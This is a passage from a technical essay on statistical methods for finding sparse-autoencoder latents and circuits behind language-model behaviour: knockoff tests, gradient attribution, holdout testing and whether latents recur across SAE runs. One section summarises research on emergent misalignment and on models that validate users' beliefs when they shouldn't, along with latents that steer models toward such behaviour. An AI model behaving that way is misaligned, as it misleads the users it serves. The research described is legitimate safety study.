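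*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses a stricter criterion, under which a variable is null if it adds no information about the label once we know all the other variables. The acting latent is null by this definition.

The definition also covers latents that matter only in combination. In one of the paper's examples, two variables are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither variable alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. If two latents determined refusals this way, testing one latent at a time would miss both. A pattern miner would find them, because the model would never refuse when both fired.

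If two latents always fire together at the same strength, however, neither helps predict the behaviour once the other is known, so both are null, even if they are the best predictors in the dictionary. Candès and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants, many of them highly correlated. They grouped variants using a correlation cutoff of 0.5 and tested one representative per group. Researchers could do the same with near-duplicate latents, and the finding would then apply to the group. But this wouldn't group split latents, which rarely fire together.

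### Synthetic copies as a control group

The method gives every latent a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, which can't contain any extra information about the label. It selects a latent only if the latent predicts the label clearly better than its copy does.

1. Generate the copies without looking at the labels. Each copy must relate to all the other latents just as its original does. Formally, exchanging any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged.
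2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the latents and the copies together. A common choice is logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the latent's own weight. This gives the statistic W = |β| − |β̃|.
4. Select the latents whose W is at or above a threshold t.

A proper knockoff of the acting latent keeps its link to "terrible", so it does as well as the real latent. Shuffling the latent's column would break that link, and the real latent would then look better than its copy despite adding nothing.

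For a null latent, W is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. Real signals produce mostly positive values, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many null latents have large positive ones. For a target false discovery rate q, the threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose 14 latents have W values of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, −0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1.

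| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |

With q = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and the method selects ten latents, but with q = 0.1 it selects none. The 1 in the numerator means that at q = 0.1 the method returns either at least ten latents or nothing, so it can't find a behaviour's latents if there are only three.

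The guarantee requires no p-values and holds for any dependence among the latents and any relationship between the latents and the label. But the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the latents. This is a reasonable requirement when unlabeled data are plentiful, as they are for language models, because the researcher can estimate the distribution by running more text through the model.

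### Film reviews in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and generated a copy of each. W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 latents.

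The first step left 98% of the dictionary untested. It ignored the labels, so it didn't bias the test, but like a support threshold it favored common latents. Seven of the ten highest-ranked latents were active on more than half of the sentences. The third-ranked latent was active on only 5%, which suggests that rarer latents can matter for sentiment and that some of the untested ones may too.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents encode sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second claim doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not the number of relevant latents it misses. His figures suggest that it missed some. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive W and 180 did not. Null latents should be split about evenly, so at most around 180 of the positive ones are null, which leaves roughly 150 or more that add something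 about sentiment. If a tenth of the list of 129 is false, it should contain only about 117 of these. A null latent also isn't necessarily noise, since it might duplicate another latent or represent something real but unrelated to sentiment, such as the film's genre.

He built the copies as equicorrelated knockoffs, which may have made the test less sensitive. In this method, every latent has the same covariance gap from its copy. Candès and colleagues warn that with many variables, this gap tends to become tiny and the copies nearly identical to the originals. If every latent had a variance of 1 and the gap were 0.02, each copy would have a correlation of 0.98 with its original, and a classifier could predict almost equally well from either.

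Null latents should have a negative W about half the time, and the copies can't contain useful information that the originals lack, because Enkhbayar generated them without the labels. A very negative W therefore isn't evidence that a latent is "actively misleading", as he also describes the latents with the lowest values. With 129 latents selected at q = 0.1, the threshold rule allows at most 11 to have a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1. The method uses the number of latents in this range, which include the five he lists from −0.297 to −0.445, to estimate how many of the 129 are false positives.

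Two other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Enkhbayar reports that selected and rejected latents differ in W by 1.79 standard deviations, but he selected them by W, so a large difference is inevitable. If we drew random numbers from a normal distribution and called the top quarter "selected", the same formula would give about 2.7. He also reports that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but he measured this on its training sentences. Accuracy on new sentences could be lower, and even high accuracy wouldn't show which latents were relevant.

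The most serious doubt is whether the 10% figure holds. Enkhbayar writes that the method doesn't need to assume normality, but he generated the copies as if the latents followed a joint Gaussian distribution. Gaussian copies are often negative and almost never exactly zero, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how much an imperfect distribution can matter. They measure how strongly the data would reveal which column is the original and which is the copy. If this measure is at most ε for every null variable, the false discovery rate is at most

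q × e^ε

With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, for example, the limit rises to 16.5%. But they assume that the real and estimated distributions allow the same values. A column full of exact zeros is obviously the original, not a copy, so their bound gives no protection here. They also cite experiments in which copies that matched only the averages and covariances of heavy-tailed data failed to control the rate.

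Even so, the selection may be roughly right. Candès and colleagues used Gaussian copies for genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2. They kept the real genetic data but simulated the disease, so they knew which variants were relevant. The false discovery rate stayed near or below its target. A researcher could easily run a similar check on latents by keeping the real activations, generating labels from a few chosen latents and counting how many others the method selects. Enkhbayar reports no such check, so the 10% false discovery rate is best read as a target.

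### Why association doesn't settle what an intervention will do

Enkhbayar acknowledges that a latent can be associated with sentiment without being causally important. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of functions, no statistic based only on activations and outputs can determine what changing the activations would do.

A record of altitude along one straight path across a hillside doesn't reveal how steep the ground is to either side. Ordinary prompts are like the path, and an intervention often steps off it. In the simplest case there are two prompts, with activations x₁ and x₂. Let F be the model's output, and let v be a direction at right angles to the line between the two points. For any number t, the function

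Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F on both prompts. Every correlation, rank test and probe based on these prompts is therefore the same for all values of t. But if we add a small amount ε of v to the activations, the change in output differs by εt, which could be any number, positive or negative.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so their activations could vary in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations, and over 99.9% of a typical steering edit, by length, lay outside those ten directions. This is partly because the groups were small. A large, varied collection of prompts would cover more directions, so the proof doesn't mean that large datasets are uninformative.

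Researchers can also avoid the problem, because they have access to the model's gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Guo and colleagues use it to define the intervention attribution,

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H is the model's activations, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them, ∇F(H) is the gradient, and E is the average over prompts. For ablating a latent on a single token, the quantity inside the average is simply minus the latent's activation times the slope of the output in the latent's decoder direction. One backward pass through the model per prompt, the calculation normally used in training, gives the attribution of every latent in the dictionary.

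Their "Turkish" example, in which the 23rd-ranked latent mattered far more than the first, shows why the gradient is useful. Ablating the first latent changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, but in a direction that barely affected the output. Per unit of change, the output was about 75 times as sensitive to the 23rd. The gradient predicted that ablating the first would change the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.012 standard deviations and that ablating the 23rd would change it by 0.224. The actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. On two other prompts, about the languages of Lebanon and Italy, the lower-ranked latent again had the larger effect, though it raised the probability of the right answer by only about one percentage point.

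### Three ways a probe can go wrong

A linear probe can also produce a prediction. We regress the output on a latent's score, then multiply the slope by the change that the intervention makes to the score. Guo and colleagues call the result ρ and show that its difference from the attribution always splits into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

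They give a small example in which each term is the only source of error.

| Activations on the prompts | Output | Intervention | ρ | α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | increase x | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
| x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | increase x₁ | 1 | 0 | omitted variable |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | edit–gradient covariance |

In the first row, the probe draws a straight line between two points, but the curve is steeper than the line at both points. In the second, the output depends only on x₂, but the probe attributes an effect to x₁ because the two always change together. The same can happen when feature splitting or absorption spreads a concept over several latents. In the third, the output is most sensitive on the prompts where the ablation removes the most, which an average slope doesn't capture.

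The third row also shows that attribution can overestimate an effect. If we set x to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and stays the same on the rest, so the average change is −0.5, as the probe predicted. The gradient gives a larger effect because the slope becomes flatter as x falls. Attribution is exact only for very small changes, and a full ablation may not be small.

### Predictions compared with real interventions

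Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The next table compares the predictions for ablating one latent at a time. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

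| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The probe scores below the 50% expected from guessing the sign at random, mostly because it often predicts zero, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong, and not because it predicts the wrong direction. It uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there, even if the latent was active earlier.

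Probes that average a latent's score over the whole prompt give a fairer comparison. They removed almost all of the blind spot, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and probe type. They also usually overstated the size of the effect, typically by a factor of three to eighteen.

The gradient predicted the sign of an effect better than its size. The correlation between predicted and real effects was above 0.94 for GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 for the Gemma models. Predictions also became less reliable as the interventions grew. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which ranking's top latent was the one with the largest steering response per unit of change.

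| Size of the steering step | By statistical importance | By probe slope | By attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five times the maximum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Random choice would be right about three times in 28. The perfect result in the first row partly follows from the method, because Guo and colleagues calculated the attributions on the same prompts they steered, and attribution and steering measure nearly the same thing for small steps. When steering at five times the maximum activation, attribution did little better than chance.

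The most useful test of methods for choosing latents used prompts that played no part in calculating the attributions. For each task, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten latents by each of several methods and ablated them together. In all 28 combinations, the set chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than the sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. It also had a larger effect than the set chosen by their statistical importance measure in 23 of the 28, but that difference could be due to the choice of tasks. That measure accounts for dependence between latents, as knockoffs do, so a more careful test of association may recover part of attribution's advantage. The comparison also favors attribution because that method chose latents specifically to maximize the effect being measured.

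### Evidence from steering

OpenAI researchers found a similar gap when they looked for latents behind emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly. They had previously compared the model before and after the training, kept the latents whose activations changed most, and then steered with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that selecting latents by activation change can discard the ones that cause the behavior.

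They instead used a model trained to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned answer and one that wasn't, both to the same prompt. For each latent, they estimated how much it had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the other. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger.

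They repeated the experiment with a model that sometimes validates users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and the same latent ranked first in both experiments. It fires most strongly on heated political argument, and steering with it produces provocative, aggressive text. It also had the strongest effect of any latent tested in both experiments, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The two lists aren't fully comparable, since one came from pairs of answers and the other from a pair of models, but steering provided a separate check on both.

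Descriptions of latents can mislead in the same way as correlations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the words a latent promotes match the text it fires on. The output score measures how well those words match the change in the model's writing when someone steers with the latent. In Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores were much better for steering. Latents with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

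*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several methods and tasks, that selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behavior often work about as well as the top-ranked ones. The paper partly attributes this to feature splitting and suggests also selecting latents that split from the same features as those already chosen.

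### Screening, ranking and confirming

These results support using association to find candidates and interventions to choose among them. A researcher studying refusals could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into three parts, keeping prompts from the same template or source together.
2. On the first part, test which latents are associated with refusal, with the subject of the prompt held constant and a false discovery rate of 10%. Knockoffs suit a few hundred latents that aren't near-duplicates. For the whole dictionary, separate tests with a correction are more practical.
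3. Decide on the exact intervention, such as setting a latent to zero on every token after the first. On the second part, calculate each latent's attribution for that intervention and rank the latents that passed the screen.
4. On the third part, ablate the 20 highest-ranked latents one at a time, then together.

The screen in step 2 keeps the list focused on latents that distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Many latents with large attributions may just help the model write grammatical English, and ablating them would affect refusals along with everything else. The screen isn't needed to save computing time, because the backward passes give attributions for the whole dictionary anyway.

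But the screen can also remove latents that affect the behaviour. A latent might be equally active on refused and answered prompts and still push the model towards refusal on all of them. To catch these, the researcher can add back the few rejected latents with the highest attributions, labelled as having failed the screen. A latent that passes the screen but has little effect may still be useful for monitoring, because it can help predict the behaviour without causing it.

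Ranking the latents first greatly reduces the number of model runs in step 4. Ablating 20 latents on 200 prompts takes 4,000 runs, while ablating all 32,768 would take about 6.6 million. Ranking also reduces the number of prompts needed to detect an effect. An ablation with no consistent effect would be equally likely to raise or lower the probability of refusal on each prompt. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 latents, ten independent prompts that all changed in the same direction would be enough to rule out chance, compared with 21 for the whole dictionary. The 20 tests need no correction for the earlier steps, because those steps did not use the third part of the data.

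A consistent effect could still be tiny or unspecific. The researcher should therefore also ablate random latents with similar activity, and check what each ablation does to outputs unrelated to refusal. Ablating the latents one at a time shows which of them matter, which ExplaiNN's test on whole groups of neurons does not. The researcher should also ablate them together, because a latent may seem unimportant on its own if another can compensate for its loss.

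The result applies only to the intervention tested. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that had become less active in misaligned models. Steering with some of them restored good behavior, but for many of the best ones, steering the original model in the opposite direction had only limited success in making it misaligned. A test that only suppressed latents in the original model would have ranked many of these latents too low.

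## Checking that a discovery recurs

A researcher with plenty of data can find patterns in one batch and test them on another, instead of correcting for every pattern in the search. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) develops this approach for pattern mining. Patterns of SAE latents also need a check on a retrained SAE. Retraining changes the latents themselves, so a pattern can hold on any amount of new text and still disappear with the next SAE.

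### Testing only the survivors

Webb's holdout method has three steps:

1. Divide the rows into an exploratory part and a holdout part.
2. Search the exploratory part in any way, without a correction, and keep a list of patterns.
3. Test the patterns on the list against the holdout part, and correct only for the length of the list.

With a million candidates, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000,000, or 0.00000005. If the search keeps 200 patterns and only those are tested on holdout rows, the threshold is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which is 5,000 times higher. The correction can ignore the other 999,800 candidates because the search didn't use the holdout rows to choose the 200. Correcting for only 200 would be invalid if the search had used the same rows to choose them. Webb criticizes an earlier program for a similar mistake, because it filtered out the weaker patterns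 and then corrected only for the tests it ran on the rest.

Holdout testing works with any search, including greedy ones such as ExplaiNN's. Webb tried it on 100 random tables, each with 10,000 rows and 100 unrelated yes/no columns. A search for the 1,000 best rules returned 1,000 for every table, even when each rule had to pass an uncorrected significance test at the 0.05 level, but holdout testing rejected all of them.

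### What the method costs

The final test uses only some of the rows, which makes it less sensitive. Whether the lenient threshold makes up for this depends on the size of the search. The next table compares how many rows an association needs, on average, to just reach each threshold, assuming an even split and 200 survivors.

| Candidates | Threshold for the whole search | Holdout threshold | Total rows needed with a holdout |
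|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 60% more |
| 1 million | 0.00000005 | 0.00025 | 15% fewer |
| 537 million (all pairs of latents) | 0.000000000093 | 0.00025 | 40% fewer |

Webb's results on ten real datasets show the same tendency. Holdout testing found the most rules on seven of them, and its relative performance improved as the search grew.

The table leaves out patterns that never reach the list, and in Webb's simulations rules were missed mainly because they never reached it. One simulation used datasets of 16,000 rows containing 40 real rules. When the search allowed up to five conditions per rule and kept the 100 rules with the highest leverage, only about 22 of the 40 passed the whole procedure, because spurious rules filled many of the 100 places. When the search kept up to 1,000 rules and applied an uncorrected significance test, all 40 passed. It therefore helps to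 use a rough version of the final test when choosing the list.

Holdout testing is a poor choice when labeled examples are scarce. In the earlier example, the model refuses 10 of 50 prompts, so half of the prompts would typically include five refusals. To reach a p-value of 0.00025 on those 25 prompts, a group of latents would have to fire on all five refused prompts and on at most one of the other 20. LAMP, which used all 50 prompts, accepted a group that fired on only five of the ten refused prompts and on no others.

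### When the two parts share templates

The guarantee assumes that the rows are independent draws from the same source, and prompts written from templates violate this. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, 50 from each, and the model refuses every prompt from four of the templates. A latent fires on a phrase that occurs in only one of those four. A random split puts about 25 of that template's prompts in the holdout half, all refused, and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁷. But these prompts all come from one template, and a template chosen at random has a one in five chance of being one the model refuses.

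Keeping each template in one half stops this latent from passing, since its phrase no longer appears in both. But the final test also has to count templates instead of prompts, or a phrase that happened to occur in one refused template in each half would still get a tiny p-value. If the holdout half has ten templates, two of them refused, there are only 45 ways to choose which two, so no p-value can fall below 1/45, or 0.022. That is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction for even three patterns. More templates would lower this minimum, but more prompts from the same templates would not. Nor would more passages from the same document, or more copies of the same text in other documents.

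New data also can't correct a bad null model. For example, the slightly low lift of unrelated latents in a TopK SAE will appear in every sample.

### Hypotheses in words

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) test written hypotheses on held-out data in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, searches for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. Its SAE takes a single embedding vector for each whole text.

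1. Train the SAE and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from its latents, which they call neurons. A penalty sets most weights to zero, and the program adjusts it until exactly 20 neurons remain.
2. For each neuron, show a language model ten texts on which the neuron fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and ask for a concept that separates them. Repeat this and keep the concept that best matches the neuron on 200 sampled texts.
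3. Have a language model mark which held-out texts contain each concept, and fit a new regression of the outcome on all 20 concepts.

The significance tests use a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to correct for the number of hypotheses. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. The correction covers only the 20 hypotheses for each dataset, and correcting for all 60 together would lower the threshold to 0.00083.

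The final regression includes all 20 concepts, so a hypothesis passes only if it adds predictive information that the other 19 don't provide. This resembles the criterion behind knockoffs, but it accounts only for the other concepts on the list.

Testing the words instead of the neuron matters because a description can be wrong. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can change the measured effect. They consider the difference in average outcome between texts where a neuron fires and texts where it doesn't, and the same difference between texts with and without the concept. If the neuron and the concept are both rare, the two differences can be at most about 1 − r apart, where r is the lower of the description's precision and recall. Their descriptions had an average F1 of 0.84, so the typical limit is at least 0.16. Fourteen of the 15 significant headline concepts had a difference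 no larger than that. For effects this small, a good match between words and neuron guarantees little, so the held-out test is still needed.

The individual effects are also weak. The AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The significant headline concepts had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, and all 20 concepts together reached 0.69.

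### When the items change

Milk is the same item in every sample of shopping data, but an SAE retrained from a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, has a new list of latents in a new order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much these lists overlap. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed.

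To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had the same 58% chance of lacking a match in each other SAE, only about 1% would lack a match in all eight. So some latents must be much more reproducible than others. The unmatched share was also leveling off as SAEs were added, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many more were added.

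The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. Between these extremes, though, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in every SAE. A minimum support threshold would therefore remove some unreproducible latents but leave many of them in.

A pattern is less likely than a single latent to recur in a second SAE, because every latent in the pattern must have a match there. If 42% of latents have a match and the matches are independent, about 18% of pairs and 7% of triples can recur. The real figures could be higher if reproducible latents tend to occur together.

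### Later estimates

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. It argues that a well-chosen SAE design can make latents highly consistent, and reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. But this score is an average correlation between matched latents, so it can be high even when many latents don't recur. For example, the average would also be 0.80 if three quarters of the latents had a correlation of 0.95 and the rest only 0.35.

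Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give each latent its own probability of reappearing. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained one with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable group only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

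*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of latents recurred in all three of its SAEs on Pythia-70M. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found under 2% on the same layer of the same model.

| | Model | Latents per SAE | Directions that must match | Share that recurs |
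|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% between two SAEs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% between two SAEs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | decoder | 64% in all three SAEs |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder | under 2% across three SAEs |

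Dictionary size and training settings probably account for much of the gap between the last two rows. The stricter matching rule doesn't explain it, because Jedryszek and Crook found matches for under 10% of latents even when they compared only decoders. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, raising the number of active latents per token from 64 to 256 cut the share of latents with a match from 64% to 3.4%, so a reproducibility figure applies only to the training setup that produced it.

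Whether a latent recurs also depends on the amount of training data, and the usual scores can fail to show this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its latents with the large-data version after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million, although its reconstruction was already close to the large-data version's at 25 million. In two of the three matched pairs they describe, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights, in which case independent runs might agree even less.

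### Can researchers make latents more reproducible?

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which raised the shared portion of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left most of the dictionary dead. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live. At these rates, the number of shared latents rises from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative gain than the rise in percentage. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

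They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. However, they left out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE because these had no valid explanation. If all the trials with those latents had failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0%.

Changing the type of SAE can make more latents stable, but it can also worsen reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of latents were stable in an older ReLU design, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. However, the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. They also pooled latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, though this method requires training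 several SAEs first.

Lim and colleagues looked for a way to identify reproducible latents with less compute, using a single SAE. Firing frequency alone had an AUC of only 0.61. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary reached 0.82, and six measures together reached 0.87. Surprisingly, latents in crowded regions were more reproducible. Such a latent might have a close match in any other SAE simply because many directions are similar to it, so they checked whether matched latents fired together. The typical correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and close to zero for second-best matches. The similarity measure is therefore useful for screening, but researchers first need several SAEs to calibrate it, and it may need adjusting for a new family of models.

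### What recurrence shows

A latent that appears in only one SAE may still capture a real feature. Paulo and Belrose found one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its closest match in another SAE was largely unrelated. If training finds a real feature only one time in ten, eight further SAEs will all miss it 43% of the time. Rare behaviors could easily produce latents like this, so deleting every latent that fails to recur would be a mistake.

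Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation for many of the failures. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane can serve as its axes, so two SAEs can describe the same plane with different directions. They tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE covered much the same region of activation space as those of another. That region is large, with an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 out of 768, so we learn much less about a latent from the shared region than we would from a direct match.

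Individually, the unstable latents also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, more than enough to offset their lower firing frequency, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions less. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. But a small average effect on ordinary text doesn't rule out a large effect on a few unusual prompts.

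Recurrence doesn't prove that the model uses a latent, because the same text and training objective can produce the same artifact every time. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so a latent for words starting with S could fail to fire on "short" in one SAE after another. The highly reproducible ReLU SAEs are trained with the kind of penalty that absorption lowers. Most of these studies also used the same data order in every run, which probably makes the SAEs agree more than fully independent ones would.

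Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a randomly initialized GPT-2, so the text alone can't explain why latents are stable. But a trained model could consistently represent a regularity in its text without using it to produce the output in question. Lim and colleagues point out that two latents can fire on the same tokens and play different causal roles. Testing whether matched latents play the same role requires ablating the latent in each SAE and comparing the effects.

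A researcher can combine the two kinds of check for a pattern among latents. Suppose a search of one SAE leaves 200 pairs, and both latents have a match in a second SAE for 35 of them, about the number expected if each latent independently has a 42% chance of a match. The researcher can test those 35 pairs in the second SAE on new documents, using a significance threshold of 0.05/35, or about 0.0014. The lack of a match doesn't refute the other 165 pairs, which remain untested. Some may involve latents that the second SAE has split or combined differently. In those cases, the researcher could look for a group of latents that fires on the same tokens and test the group as a single item.

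## Treating circuits as patterns

Attention heads and neurons are fixed parts of a model, unlike SAE latents, which change whenever researchers retrain the SAE. When circuits are made of heads and neurons, researchers can therefore count how often each one appears in circuits from different prompts, samples and searches.

### One circuit per prompt

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", a model should continue with "Anna". Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter for this task. They write a corrupted prompt with a different right answer, for example by swapping the names. Then they run the model on the original prompt but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the probability of "Anna" drops sharply, the component matters.

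The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another.

Patching takes a separate run for each component or edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

score = (a′ − a) · g

Here a and a′ are the activations on the original and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even if the activation matters. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring components or edges.

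Researchers usually average each edge's scores over all prompts before selecting edges, which gives one circuit for the whole task. An edge that scores 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest then has the same average as an edge that scores 1 on every prompt. Selecting edges separately for each prompt distinguishes the two. This produces a database of graphs, one per prompt, and an edge's support is the share of graphs that contain it.

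### Mining graphs whose nodes have names

Data miners have searched databases of graphs for decades, mostly for fragments that many molecules share. The main difficulty is recognizing when two descriptions refer to the same fragment. A ring of six carbon atoms can be listed from any atom in either direction, which gives 12 descriptions of one ring. In 2002, Yan and Han published gSpan, an algorithm that gives each fragment one standard description. Each walk through a fragment produces a list of edges in the order they were reached, and gSpan uses the list that comes first in a fixed ordering. It then extends the fragment one edge at a time and discards any extension with a nonstandard description. Adding an edge can't increase support, so gSpan stops extending a fragment that is too rare, just as Apriori does with itemsets.

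Circuits from one language model are much easier to mine because each component is unique. A model has only one head 7 in layer 10, whereas a molecule can contain many carbon atoms. A subgraph is therefore a set of named edges, and a circuit contains it if all those edges are present. An ordinary itemset miner can check this, with prompts as rows and edges as items. If the researcher wants only connected subgraphs, the program can check that separately.

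gSpan becomes useful again when the names don't carry over, as between two models or two SAEs. For example, many models copy repeated text with a pair of heads, one that attends to the previous token and a later one that uses this information to find what came next. To find such pairs across models, a researcher could label heads by role and search for the pattern of labels. The results would then depend on whether the labels were right.

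### Components recur, but neurons mostly don't

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a circuit for each prompt in six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt's circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least a fraction P of its prompt circuits, so P is a minimum support threshold.

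However, this threshold applies to single nodes rather than sets of nodes. At P = 50%, two nodes could each appear in half of the prompt circuits but never in the same one, and both would still belong to the task's circuit. At P = 85%, any two nodes in the task's circuit must appear together in at least 70% of the prompt circuits. An itemset miner would compute their joint support directly.

The table gives the results for EAP-IG with P = 50%.

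| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
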